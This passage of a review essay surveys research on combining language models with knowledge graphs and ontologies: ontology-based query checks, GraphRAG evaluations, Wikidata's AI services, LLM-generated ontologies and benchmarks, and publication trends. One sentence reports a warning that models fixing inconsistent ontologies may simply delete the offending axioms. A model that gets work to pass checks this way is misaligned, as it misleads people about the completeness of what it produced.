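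A check like Allemang and Sequeda's might catch the remaining errors. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested this idea independently. The researchers asked seven language models 210 questions about UniProt, a large graph of proteins, three times each. Unlike GPT-4 in the insurance tests, these models could run queries and see the results before answering. Software then compared every query with UniProt's published ontology.

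The check flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the right ones, which is little better than flagging at random. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 250 wrong, it would flag about 47 wrong answers and 126 right ones. Given one chance to revise, the models corrected 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 1% of the flagged right ones. In the same batch, they would correct about 13 answers and spoil one. Accuracy after revision was not detectably different when the models were just asked to re-check their answers, without being told the fault.

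Orzechowski and colleagues give an example of why ontology checks miss so many wrong queries. Someone asks who founded Dublin, and the model writes a query for people born in Dublin. The query fits the ontology because Dublin is a place and so can be a birthplace, and it returns people, but it answers a different question. When the researchers deliberately changed the meaning of 245 correct queries, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum, checking against the published ontology caught none of the changes. Two annotators also reviewed a sample of 64 real errors that no check had flagged, and the most common were a wrong path through the graph and a wrong filter.

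The false alarms came largely from faults in the ontologies. UniProt's ontology declares that a certain property takes decimal numbers, but all 139 of that property's values are whole numbers. The ontology of Rhea, a graph of chemical reactions, omits four properties that each appear tens of thousands of times in the data. An ontology that the researchers derived from the data raised far fewer false alarms on real answers (3.5%) but also caught fewer errors (8.2%).

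The 2024 result probably doesn't transfer to newer models. GPT-4 wrote its insurance queries without testing them and made structural mistakes, which an ontology can detect. A model that can test its queries can detect most of these mistakes itself, because they usually return nothing, so the errors that remain are errors of interpretation. In the UniProt test, only 2.5% of the wrong answers came with an empty result.

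### GraphRAG

The experiments so far assume that somebody already has a graph. In 2024 a team at Microsoft proposed having a language model build one from ordinary documents. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, designed GraphRAG for questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Ordinary RAG cuts documents into chunks and fetches the few that most resemble the question, and no few chunks contain the themes of a thousand. GraphRAG prepares the collection in advance:

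1. Software cuts the documents into chunks of 600 tokens.
2. A language model reads each chunk and lists the people, organisations and places in it and the relationships between them, with a short description of each.
3. Software merges entities with exactly the same name and builds a graph.
4. A clustering program divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links to one another, and divides these into smaller communities.
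5. A language model writes a summary of each community, from the smallest upwards.

To answer a question, a model writes partial answers from batches of summaries and scores each one for helpfulness. It then combines the most helpful ones into a final answer.

Such a graph is much looser than Wikidata. Because step 3 matches entities by name alone, it merges different entities that share a name, as the early versions of GPTKB did. The extraction can also add claims that the text doesn't contain. In an example from Edge and colleagues, a passage states that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has just listed on a stock exchange. The model is supposed to extract that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until the listing, but the passage doesn't say that Quantum Systems sold its stake.

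For the first evaluation, a language model generated 125 questions about each of two collections, one of podcast transcripts and one of news articles. A second model compared pairs of answers. It rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than ordinary RAG's in 72% to 83% of comparisons and more diverse in 62% to 82%, but always rated ordinary RAG's more direct.

Edge and colleagues also tested a third, less discussed method that uses no graph. It divides the entire text into batches, has a model write partial answers from each, and combines them. The judge slightly preferred GraphRAG, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of factual claims per answer. Both produced about 31 to 34, compared with 25 to 27 for ordinary RAG, so most of the benefit came from reading everything. The graph reduced the amount of text to read for each question, from a million tokens for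 the full podcast transcripts to about 27,000 for their top-level summaries. That saving matters to a company that asks hundreds of questions about one collection. For a single question, building the graph takes more tokens than it saves, and several current models can read about a million tokens in one prompt.

Edge and colleagues counted claims without checking whether they were true, so their evaluation did not measure hallucination. They listed a comparison of fabrication rates as further work.

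### Comparisons with ordinary retrieval

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined the use of models to judge answers. They had LightRAG, a GraphRAG-style system, answer the same questions twice and asked a model which set of answers was better. The two sets should have tied, but one won 90% of the time because its answers were longer and came first in the prompt. A difference of 25 tokens in answers of about 200 was enough to shift the win rates by more than 50 points, and adding meaningless words could raise them.

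Zeng and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders, matched their lengths, allowed ties and repeated the comparison 25 times. LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat ordinary RAG in 66.7% of comparisons on a set of agricultural textbooks. After the corrections it won 39.1%, and ordinary RAG was slightly better overall. Microsoft's GraphRAG and a variant called FastGraphRAG stayed ahead of ordinary RAG, but mostly by less than ten points, and their lead grew with the size of the collection. The corrections are imperfect, since the researchers sometimes had to pad a short answer to the required length.

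Answers to questions with known answers can be scored without judges. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) used several sets of such questions, keeping the chunks, the limits and the small open model that wrote the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, the same throughout. The first two columns of the table are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the others are shares of questions answered correctly. The last column covers questions that the documents can't answer, where the right response is to say so.

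| Method | Single facts | Joined facts | News questions, mostly joined | Unanswerable news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| Triples from an extracted graph | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| The triples plus their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5% | 97.3% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, searching near the named entities | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, high-level summaries only | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 19.3% |
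| HippoRAG2 (the graph helps to choose text chunks) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 85.7% |

Ordinary RAG did best on questions about single facts, while the better graph methods were a few points ahead on questions that required combining facts. The graph methods did especially well on questions about the order of events, where GraphRAG's local search scored 50.6% and ordinary RAG scored 30.7%. Giving the model only triples was the worst method by far. Han and colleagues found that only about 65% of the entities needed as answers were in the extracted graph, so the model often couldn't find the answer there.

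The last column tests the claim that graphs cure hallucination most directly. With the high-level summaries, the model made up answers to about four in five unanswerable questions. Bare triples made it slightly more careful than ordinary RAG, but every other use of the graph that left out the exact source text or widened the search made it less careful. With a larger model writing the answers, a better graph, extracted by GPT-4o, raised the overall score from 65.8% to 75.1% but lowered the score on unanswerable questions from 91.4% to 81.1%, probably because many loosely related facts give a model more material for a plausible answer. *LinearRAG* (2025), which proposes a competing method, similarly found that only 37% to 55% of what graph methods retrieved was relevant, compared with 63% for ordinary RAG. Llama 3.1 is an old and small model, and a current one would probably decline unanswerable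 questions more often with any of these methods.

Graphs take more time and computation to build. Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to prepare the news articles for ordinary RAG and 5,560 seconds for GraphRAG, although GraphRAG then retrieved material slightly faster. On a set of long documents, HippoRAG2 used 220.6 million tokens in total. Ordinary RAG used 32.9 million, nearly all of them to turn text into numbers for searching, a step that takes little computation.

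The two approaches got different questions right, so Han and colleagues also gave the model both sets of material, which improved accuracy on the news questions by 6.4% over the best single method. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* found that an agent that chooses what to look up next, using a few simple search tools, did better than either approach. The agent can find Blum and then look up Blum's birthplace, which removes much of the need to link the two beforehand.

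### Faults in the graph, and Wikidata's services

An answer grounded in a knowledge graph can't be more reliable than the graph itself. Curated scientific graphs contain contradictions. For example, some subjects in UniProt have two values for properties that should have only one. Orzechowski and colleagues also examined a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of which used identifiers that weren't in the graph's own ontology. Most were renamed terms, but a model that wrote its queries from the ontology would have found very little.

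Wikidata's main weakness is incompleteness. According to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, it has about 119 million entries and around 24,000 volunteers, or some 5,000 entries per volunteer. Programs import much of the content from other databases, including their mistakes. Famous subjects get the most attention, though even Yann LeCun's entry was incomplete in 2021. Grounding was supposed to help most with obscure subjects, which language models know little about, but Wikidata may hold almost nothing on some of them, so grounding helps least there. Errors and corrections in Wikidata both reach every application that relies on it.

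On 1 October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that runs Wikidata, released a free service for AI developers. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) presents it as a way to make language models more transparent and reliable and as a counterweight to big technology companies. The service turns Wikidata entries into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that entries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for "highest honour in computing" can then find the Turing Award, even though the award's name contains none of those words. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reported that the team had spent a year converting 30 million entries, about a quarter of the total. It's FOSS's *Wikidata Launches Free Vector Database as Open Alternative to Closed AI Systems* (2025) found the service, then in early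 testing, slow and buggy in places.

Wikimedia Deutschland also offers a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The server lets a model search for entries and properties, see how entries are connected, and run SPARQL queries. Philippe Saadé, who manages the project and presented it at WikidataCon, described its aim as reducing invented identifiers and wrong assumptions about Wikidata's structure (Saadé 2025).

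This deals with two of the failures on the question about Latin American winners. The model can look up the codes for the award and for "place of birth" instead of guessing them, and it can check Blum's entry to see whether a birthplace links to a city or a country before it writes the query. It still can't supply a birthplace that no editor has entered. Vector search also returns the nearest entries whether or not any of them is the right one, so someone who asks about a person missing from Wikidata may get an answer about somebody similar, with a real Wikidata reference attached.

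## Building ontologies and knowledge graphs with language models

Building a knowledge graph by hand is slow and expensive, so even researchers who distrusted language models hoped to use them for it. This has largely worked for plain triples. GPTKB 2.0 produced true triples for a tiny fraction of a cent each, and GraphRAG's software extracts a rough graph from any collection of documents. Ontologies are harder because a reasoner will apply a wrong axiom to every fact the axiom covers.

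### From a question to an axiom

Ontology engineers usually begin by writing competency questions, the questions an ontology must be able to answer. One question for the African Wildlife Ontology, a small ontology of plants and animals, is "Which plants eat animals?" The wording suggests two classes, Plant and Animal, and a relation, eats. The answer also needs a class that the question doesn't name, CarnivorousPlant, and two axioms about it:

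```
CarnivorousPlant SubClassOf Plant
CarnivorousPlant SubClassOf (eats some Animal)
```

The second axiom means that every carnivorous plant eats at least one animal. The engineer then runs a reasoner. If a colleague has added an axiom that no plant eats an animal, the reasoner will report that CarnivorousPlant can't have any members, and one of them has to change their axiom. Finally, the engineer aligns the result with existing ontologies, for example by linking this Plant class to the plant class in a larger biological ontology, so that a program can combine data described with either.

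Researchers have tried language models at each of these steps. *Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering* (Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón, 2025), a review for the Semantic Web Journal, covers 30 papers from 2018 to 2024. The models did well on the early steps. In one project, experts rated over 80% of the generated competency questions as grammatical and relevant. In another, models turned competency questions into SPARQL with F1 scores between 88% and 96%. But the projects used different data and measures, so nobody can rank them. Several papers covered more than one task, and the reviewers counted each task as a separate study, which gave 41 studies, 14 of them without an experiment. Only four studies explicitly involved people such as domain experts, even though the technology's main promise is to save experts' time.

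### The first systematic test

Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2023), in *LLMs4OL*, tested eleven models, from BERT to GPT-4, on three parts of the job:

- Term typing: the model gets a term, such as the name of a disease or a place, and has to give its type.
- Taxonomy discovery: the model judges whether one type is a superclass of another.
- Relation extraction: the model judges whether some other relation holds between two types.

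The correct answers came from existing resources, including WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, and UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies.

Language models were less accurate at term typing when there were many types to choose from. GPT-3.5 scored 91.7% on WordNet, where the only types were noun, verb, adjective and adverb. The best score was about 40% on GeoNames, which has 680 types of place, and 16.1% on a cancer vocabulary with 125 types.

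| Task and source | Best model without extra training | Flan-T5-XL before extra training | Flan-T5-XL after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, WordNet | 91.7% (GPT-3.5) | 52.2% | 86.3% |
| Typing, cancer vocabulary | 16.1% (GPT-4) | 9.8% | 32.8% |
| Superclasses, UMLS | 78.1% (GPT-4) | 64.3% | 79.3% |
| Superclasses, schema.org | 74.4% (GPT-3.5) | 42.7% | 91.7% |
| Other relations, UMLS | 49.5% (Flan-T5-XL) | 49.5% | 53.1% |

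The scores for superclasses and other relations are worse than they look. They appear to be F1 scores averaged over the true and false statements, since one model's 20.3% on other relations is almost exactly what it would get by always answering "false". Random guessing would score about 50% on superclasses and 47% on other relations by this measure, so the 49.5% that Babaei Giglou and colleagues call fairly good was hardly better than chance.

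Babaei Giglou and colleagues concluded that language models without extra training were "not sufficiently suitable" for building ontologies that require much reasoning and expertise, but that models with extra training might work as assistants. Results for Flan-T5-XL, a small open model from Google, support the second conclusion on most of the data, although extra training made the model worse at assigning types to place names.

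Newer models do better. The review of 30 papers reports that GPT-4o won six subtasks in a 2024 challenge built on LLMs4OL, with an F1 score of 72.8% and no extra training. *Heterogeneous LLM Methods for Ontology Learning* (2025) describes the 2025 challenge, which also had systems extract the terms from raw documents. However, Babaei Giglou and colleagues had listed six parts of ontology learning and left finding axioms for last. The tasks in *When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) still did not include it, although a reasoner can infer very little without axioms.

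### A whole ontology from 150 words

*Extended NeOn-GPT* (Fathallah, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes models through all the steps of building an ontology in order. The software assigns a model the role of an expert in a field and gives it a description of the field in 120 to 150 words, 10 to 15 key phrases and a few worked examples. The model writes requirements and competency questions, then extracts entities, arranges them in a hierarchy and connects them with relations. Human engineers supply fragments of existing ontologies for it to reuse. The model then writes the ontology in OWL and adds axioms about the relations, example individuals and comments.

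Conventional programs check the draft for syntax errors, logical contradictions and common modelling mistakes. When a check fails, the software sends the model the error message and the faulty fragment and asks for a repair, up to 25 times for each kind of check. Before these repairs, seven of the 16 drafts contained logical contradictions and 14 had at least one critical modelling mistake. After the repairs, no draft had either problem.

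This result reflects well on reasoners, the older technology, because they found faults that the models had introduced. But Fathallah and colleagues warn that models may repair an ontology by deleting the axioms that cause inconsistencies, which leaves it consistent but less complete.

A consistent ontology can also be absurd. GPT-4o's wine ontology passed the reasoners' checks at the first attempt, but it declared 72 relations reflexive, which means that everything has the relation to itself. The expert ontology has no reflexive relations. If "made from" is reflexive, and the ontology also states that only wines are made from something and that they are made only from grapes, a reasoner must conclude that everything in the ontology is both a wine and a grape. The reasoner finds no contradiction in this unless an axiom states that a wine can't be a grape.

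Fathallah and colleagues compared the 16 ontologies, made by four models in four fields, with ontologies that experts had built:

| Field | Classes, expert | Classes, generated | Levels in the hierarchy, expert | Levels, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 138 | 51–267 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Chemical information | 349 | 32–163 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Environmental microbiology | 8,892 | 92–342 | 27 | 1–3 |
| Sewer networks | 115 | 110–141 | 4 | 2–4 |

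Fathallah and colleagues attribute the shallow hierarchies in microbiology to a systematic limitation of language models. Their prompts may be partly responsible, since the software gives the model targets for size and depth. The example they quote asks for "at least 30 entities with three levels of subclassing". They acknowledge that a person couldn't write down 8,892 classes from a 150-word description either. They ran each combination of model and field once, so they can't tell how much the results vary by chance, and they did not measure whether the method saves engineers time.

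### What similarity scores miss

The main evidence that the generated ontologies resemble the expert ones is a similarity score. A small language model converts the name and description of each generated entity into a vector. The software compares this vector with those of all the entities in the expert ontology and keeps the highest score. It does the same for triples. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.

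A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated ontologies would score. The method also finds a best match for every generated entity but does not lower the score when the model leaves out an expert class. Similarity was highest in environmental microbiology, where the generated ontologies had at most 4% as many classes as the expert one. Fathallah and colleagues attribute the high similarity to the many texts about biology and the environment in the training data. The size of the expert ontology also contributes, because the software is more likely to find a close match among 8,892 classes.

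Scoring triples by vector similarity is worst at catching logical errors. For example, if a model reversed the triple (OrganicCompound, subClassOf, Molecule), the result would mean that every molecule, including water, is an organic compound. The reversed triple has the same words, so its vector would probably be very similar and it would score nearly as well as the correct one.

*CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures what such scores leave out. It uses six published ontologies and 118 competency questions. For each question, the researchers recorded the classes, relations and axioms that the answer requires, as with the carnivorous plants. Nine models then generated ontologies from the questions, and software scored the results at several levels. The table gives average F1 scores, except in the last row.

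| What had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| Names of classes | 59.7% |
| Names of relations | 31.8% |
| Which classes each relation connects | 12.4% |
| Axioms | 15.0% |
| The class hierarchy, including what a reasoner can infer | 16.7% |
| Questions for which the model produced every required axiom | 2.1% |

On an ontology for water management, the models found about 65% of the class names by this measure but scored no more than 6% on axioms. The expert ontology classifies a water meter as a meter, a meter as a sensor and a sensor as a device. The models tended to attach sensors directly to a top-level class such as Asset and leave out these links, which a reasoner can't fill in. When the models could use a reasoner and a tool that scans for modelling mistakes, they produced an average of 24.2% of the axioms required for a question, up from 18.3%.

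The 2.1% score is harsh because the software counts an axiom only if it matches the expert version almost exactly, and an ontology can be good without matching. An engineer could reasonably leave out CarnivorousPlant and let a query find any plant in the data that eats an animal. *LLMs for Ontology Engineering*, by Garijo, Poveda-Villalón and colleagues, points out that a generated ontology may have several valid counterparts. Part of the loss comes from names that the software failed to match. When Li and colleagues counted only the axioms whose terms had matched, the score rose to 35.3%, which is still low. All nine models came from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

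### Test data the models have already seen

These tests use published ontologies, so Heiko Paulheim's warning that language models have been trained on the test data applies to all of them. The wine ontology is an example in the W3C's guide to OWL, and training data taken from the web probably contains many copies of it. Fathallah and colleagues first tested their method on wine alone, and added the other fields partly because the models might have been trained on the wine ontology.

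Li and colleagues admit that the ontologies behind CQ4OE, and some of the questions, may also be in the training data. They reply that the scores are low anyway, and that their links between questions and axioms are new. The first reply is a fair but limited defense, because exposure should raise scores and so casts more doubt on good results than bad ones. Exposure also doesn't explain the differences between ontologies very well. When the models only had to name the classes and relations in each question, they averaged 90.5% on the African Wildlife Ontology and 48.0% on the wine ontology, although both are public.

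Garijo and colleagues propose hiding part of each benchmark from web crawlers and running full evaluations on request. Paulheim proposes a stricter remedy, using test data only once. This would deal with memorised answers, but researchers could no longer measure improvement by testing later models on the same questions. Paulheim also distrusts the common practice of using one language model to grade another, since both may have seen the answers.

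### Judging an ontology by how well a model works with it

Sequeda suggested judging an ontology by how well a language model works with it, which doesn't require a single correct ontology for comparison. Two engineers could model an insurance business in different ways, give both ontologies to the same language model, ask it the same business questions and count the right answers. Questions about a company's private data would also be new to the model.

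An ontology can score well on Sequeda's measure because its comments are clear, even if its axioms are poor. Fitch and Kurtz's model did worse once they had removed their ontology's labels and comments. This bias could favor generated ontologies, because Fathallah and colleagues found that language models write more comments relative to logical axioms than experts do. The ranking could also change with each new model, because a stronger one needs less explanation. Anyone who runs a reasoner over the ontology needs correct axioms, however well a chatbot does with it. The measure suits ontologies used mainly by language models, which will become more common.

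### Checking with a model's help

Engineers usually check whether an ontology can answer its competency questions by trying to write SPARQL queries that return the expected answers. In a study presented at ISWC 2025, 19 ontology engineers did this, sometimes with suggestions from a language model and sometimes with only the editor Protégé. Correct suggestions improved their decisions, but wrong ones led to worse decisions than having no help, according to the summary in *When CQs Go Wrong* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026).

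So the engineers relied heavily on the suggestions, and whether such a tool helps on balance depends on how often it is right. A wrong suggestion does more damage than it would in the planning systems, where a program rejects bad plans, because the engineers have to catch the error themselves.

Lippolis and colleagues also studied which questions caused trouble. One was "Which resources mention an organ builder?" The researchers used "resources" to mean documents or records, but similar words in French, German, Spanish and several other languages also refer to money, and some participants searched the ontology for financial terms. Somebody had to ask whoever wrote the question what it meant, because neither a reasoner nor a better language model could have settled that.

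### Fitting new classes to old ones

An ontology is more useful if programs can combine its data with other people's. Engineers therefore match its classes to those in existing ontologies, and often place them under a top-level ontology, which defines very general categories such as object and process.

Some matching systems show a language model two classes and ask whether they mean the same thing. Two ontologies with 10,000 classes each have 100 million possible pairs, so a search that needs less computation has to pick the candidates first. Sequeda singled out KROMA, a system at ISWC 2025 that combines retrieval with a language model in this way, as an example of the rethinking that knowledge engineering needs. Several of the matching papers in the review by Li and colleagues took their test data from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, a long-running contest. Paulheim co-wrote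 one of these papers, so the warning about public test data applies to some of Paulheim's own work.

A wrong match between ontologies can do a lot of harm. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, note that "cow" can mean any bovine or only a female one. Suppose a farm's ontology uses the wide sense, which includes bulls, a vet's ontology uses the narrow one, and a language model declares the two classes equivalent. A reasoner will then conclude that every bull is female. It will report a contradiction only if the ontologies also state that bulls are male and that nothing is both male and female.

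Köhler and Neuhaus wanted to know which top-level categories ChatGPT used without being given any. They asked indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer, and noted the categories in the answers. Asking ChatGPT directly for definitions was misleading. It defined physical and abstract entities so that everything had to be one or the other, never both, but then described national flags as both.

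ChatGPT regularly divided things into concrete and abstract, objects and occurrences, and living and non-living. But it classed shadows as concrete entities in one conversation and denied this in another, and it was equally inconsistent about whether litter is an artefact. Removing the randomness from the model's output makes it give the same answer to identical wording, but a small rewording can still reverse that answer.

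The stable core is also a problem if it differs from the ontology that an engineer wants to extend. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a widely used top-level ontology, has no category for abstract entities, while ChatGPT's main division was between abstract and concrete. Köhler and Neuhaus expect that a model using its own categories would extend BFO incoherently.

The tests covered only GPT-3.5, and newer models are probably more consistent. Engineers can also put BFO's definitions in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to rely on its own. The advice to ask in several wordings and compare the answers still seems sensible, and it takes little effort to follow.

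### Can ontology building be fully automated?

Neuhaus has a more basic objection, which better models would not remove. Neuhaus and Hastings, in *The illusory goal of automating ontology development*, argue roughly as follows:

1. An ontology records knowledge that a group accepts, not one person's view.
2. In nearly every field, experts disagree when the project starts, so building the ontology includes creating an agreement.
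3. Agreement is the result of a social process in which people take part.
4. "By definition, a participatory process cannot be fully automated", so neither can ontology building.

They use "agreement" to mean a working agreement on what kinds of things a field talks about and how these are related. The experts on the project and the wider community that will use the ontology must share it. A language model can't learn an agreement from the literature if the literature doesn't contain one. It learns to reproduce each side's way of talking in the right context, so it may say in one context that X is a kind of Y and deny it in another. Köhler's experiment with shadows and litter fits that account.

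The last step is trivially true, since nobody can automate people's participation without removing the people. The argument depends more on defining an ontology as shared knowledge, a definition that goes back to Rudi Studer and colleagues in 1998. Anyone who rejects that definition can accept the rest of the argument and still automate the writing of formal class hierarchies. Neuhaus and Hastings also argue that experts are less likely to adopt an ontology that takes one side of a controversy, that users who understand its terms differently can't combine their data, and that an ontology that includes both sides will probably be incoherent.

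These are good reasons to want users to accept an ontology, but they don't show that users must help write it. A single engineer or a model could publish a draft that others adopt because it is useful, and agreement would follow. People may well be more willing to accept a standard if they had a say in it, but the evidence for that would have to come from studying ontology projects.

Not every useful ontology needs agreement among experts. An airline can decide its refund policy without anyone else's consent. GPT-4 did better on the insurance questions with an ontology, whether or not other insurers would have modelled the business the same way. Neuhaus and Hastings allow an exception to the need for agreement when an ontology represents a standards document, and call such cases rare. Inside companies they are common, since contracts, regulations and database designs have already settled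 many questions. Sequeda similarly argues that companies want to organise their own limited body of knowledge, not the world's. But departments within a company can disagree about what counts as a customer, and then somebody has to get them to agree.

The same exception came up in the written discussion of Neuhaus's March 2024 talk, recorded in Ontolog Forum's *Ontology Summit 2024 LLMs, Ontologies and KGs* (2024). Alexandru Todor, of the German standards body DIN, objected that a model trained on standards documents has learned from texts that people had already agreed on. Gary Berg-Cross replied that such a model may use an existing consensus but does not build one by a reasoned process. Both can be right, because a model could do nearly all the work of turning a finished standard into OWL and still be unable to replace the committee that wrote it.

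Neuhaus and Hastings's argument is convincing for an international terminology like SNOMED CT. A doctor in one country must be able to rely on what a doctor in another meant by a diagnosis, and a program can't make that commitment for either of them. The conclusion is modest, though, because few researchers propose removing people altogether. The work a model could save depends on how much of the total consists of reaching agreement. If that share is nine tenths, a model that did everything else would save a tenth of the work. None of the experiments here measured that share.

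Models might also make it easier for experts to reach agreement. Neuhaus and Hastings observe that disagreements in the literature are often implicit, so experts may not notice that they use a word differently. A model's inconsistent answers are useful for finding such words. An engineer could ask a model in twenty wordings whether a shadow is a physical object, and put the question on the agenda if the answers differ. Dan Brickley, another participant in the 2024 discussion, saw the lack of a single view as an advantage, writing that models "contain multitudes, and that's their huge strength". Brickley had asked Claude for two or three ways to represent caves in a small ontology, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. A committee can start from such a list and spend its time choosing among the options.

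The experiment with the 19 engineers suggests a danger in this, because people who follow a model's wrong suggestions when checking an ontology may also follow them when negotiating one. If all the committee members consult the same model beforehand, they may arrive in agreement without having found out where their own views differ.

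## How the field's papers, conferences and jobs changed

The KR community quickly reached an agreement about language models, and its members had a large stake in it. In their 2023 manifesto, Delgrande and colleagues wrote, without giving figures, that the successes of machine learning had overshadowed KR, which now had fewer open academic positions and attracted fewer students and researchers. They thought this might also explain why KR research was strongest in Europe, and they admitted that other computer scientists often saw the field as highly theoretical, "perhaps esoteric".

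Most of their remedies concerned the KR conference. They wanted it to make more room for working applications, data sets and benchmark problems, to run competitions between systems, and to meet alongside ISWC and the large machine learning conferences. They also worried that researchers with new results may send them elsewhere because KR papers run to 9 or 10 pages, compared with 5 or 6 at the big AI conferences. The main KR textbook was nearly 20 years old, and they did not know who would write a new one.

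None of these measures was specifically about language models. The organisers of the KR conference have since followed some of the advice on inviting speakers from neighbouring fields. Two of the three invited talks listed for 2026 were on machine learning.

### How many papers

In *A Bibliometric Analysis on the Integration of Large Language Models and Knowledge* (2026), Ghemmaz, Bouzid and colleagues counted publications that combine language models with knowledge graphs. On 1 December 2025 they searched the citation databases Scopus and Web of Science for records whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for each topic, such as "LLM" and "linked data".

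| Year | Publications | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | |
| 2021 | 51 | 14 |
| 2022 | 103 | 52 |
| 2023 | 374 | 271 |
| 2024 | 1,329 | 955 |
| 2025 | 1,825 | 496 |

Ghemmaz and colleagues see continuous acceleration in these figures, but the increase in 2025 was about half that of 2024. Some of the slowdown may be because databases had not yet added all the new papers when the search was run. The totals are also somewhat inflated. About 6.5% of the records are "conference reviews", which usually describe a whole volume of proceedings. The search terms were also broad enough to pick up papers that mention one of the two subjects only in passing.

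Most of this growth took place outside the KR community. ISWC published 63 of the 3,719 items, or 1.7%. The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference on language processing, published 122. The ACL papers averaged about 10.5 citations and the ISWC papers about 1.2, though some of that gap may exist because the ISWC papers are newer. First authors in China wrote 41% of the publications and those in the United States 18%. Germany came third with 6%, so this work, unlike KR research, is not concentrated in Europe.

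The community's own conferences changed less than these totals suggest. The next table counts titles that contain "language model" or an abbreviation of it. The last column also includes titles that mention retrieval-augmented generation, or generative, agentic or foundation models. The titles come from ISWC's *Accepted Papers* for 2024, ESWC's *Research, In-Use and Resource Papers* (2025) and *Accepted Research, Resource, and In-Use Papers* (2026), and, for ISWC 2025, the recorded talks on VideoLectures' *24th International Semantic Web Conference (ISWC), Nara 2025* (2025).

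| Conference | Titles | Naming a language model | With the wider terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISWC 2024, main tracks | 44 | 10 (23%) | 10 (23%) |
| ESWC 2025, main tracks | 45 | 8 (18%) | 9 (20%) |
| ISWC 2025, recorded talks | 58 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| ESWC 2026, main tracks | 55 | 5 (9%) | 10 (18%) |

The figure for ISWC 2025 is too low, because the site cuts long titles short and at least two papers that name language models have no recording there. A title count also misses any paper that uses a model without naming it in the title. Researchers at ESWC probably changed their vocabulary more than their subject between 2025 and 2026, because the share seems to halve over that period but hardly falls when the count includes the wider terms.

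In every row, at least three quarters of the titles mention neither language models nor anything close to them. They are about storing triples, validating data, matching ontologies or predicting missing links, as they might have been in 2019. None of the four papers that won ISWC 2025's research, student, resource and in-use awards mentions language models in its title, according to Sequeda's list, but the best poster and the best demo were both about the contents of language models. One of the 12 doctoral projects at ISWC 2024 mentioned language models in its title.

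### Workshops, sessions and governance

Conference organisers mostly made room for language models by adding events. ISWC 2024 had a special session on them with 15 papers, separate from the main tracks. Several of these papers proposed benchmarks, for instance for model-generated ontologies. In 2025 the main programme included a session called "Knowledge Graphs and LLMs". LLMs4OL, the challenge on building ontologies with language models, drew 11 teams that year, its second (Babaei Giglou et al., 2025, *LLMs4OL 2025*).

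Workshops on giving graphs to models have become regular events. The *2nd Workshop on Graph-enhanced LLMs for trustwOrthy Web data management* (GLOW, 2026) proposes graphs as a layer that grounds and validates a model's output. The call for RAGE-KG (2026), a workshop at the same conference, also includes the question of how to make linked data usable by models. This reverses the usual question by treating models as a new kind of user for data the community already publishes.

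ISWC 2025 also tried a new format, modelled on Dagstuhl seminars, in which four workshops had only discussion and no presentations. Sequeda, who helped to organise them, reports that the sessions were packed. Open University staff ran one on trust and accountability in AI agents that use personal knowledge graphs, according to the university.

The Semantic Web Science Association, which oversees ISWC, also took on the governance of ESWC, bringing the two main Semantic Web conferences under one body. The organisers opened ESWC in June 2025 with a joint statement on the change. The Open University's account, by a group with members in the association and on ESWC's steering committee, describes the change as strengthening the link between the European and global "symbolic AI communities". It gives no sign that the conferences were in difficulty. They involve many of the same people, so a shared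 association would make sense whether the field was growing or shrinking.

ESWC's organisers have also changed how they describe the conference. In VideoLectures' *22th Extended Semantic Web Conference (ESWC), Portorož 2025* (2025), the E stands for "Extended", and the conference aims to broaden its focus to related research areas. In ESWC's call for participation (2026), the E stands for "European", and the conference covers "the Semantic Web and Knowledge Graphs". This fits with that year's call for papers, in which the organisers insisted that semantic technology remains a field of its own. Delgrande and colleagues had recommended the opposite course to the KR conference.

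### What researchers expected in 2023

For ESWC's twentieth edition, Irene Celino and Heiko Paulheim invited researchers to submit papers written as if for the 2043 conference, with invented experiments and references. They received ten submissions and accepted eight (Celino and Paulheim, 2023, *The Time Traveler's Guide to Semantic Web Research*). Researchers wrote the papers between February and April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and presented them on 31 May.

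One paper described the "standard language model" of the 2030s, which developers enrich and regularise with ontologies. Another described a "large general model", a structured counterpart to the large language model, arriving in 2027. In a third, volunteers share knowledge through an open network called Know4All, which competes with a private platform owned by Google. The papers assumed language models would remain in use, and several gave structured knowledge an important place beside them. None of the papers predicted a crucial role for linked open data, although the community had spent much of the previous fifteen years promoting it.

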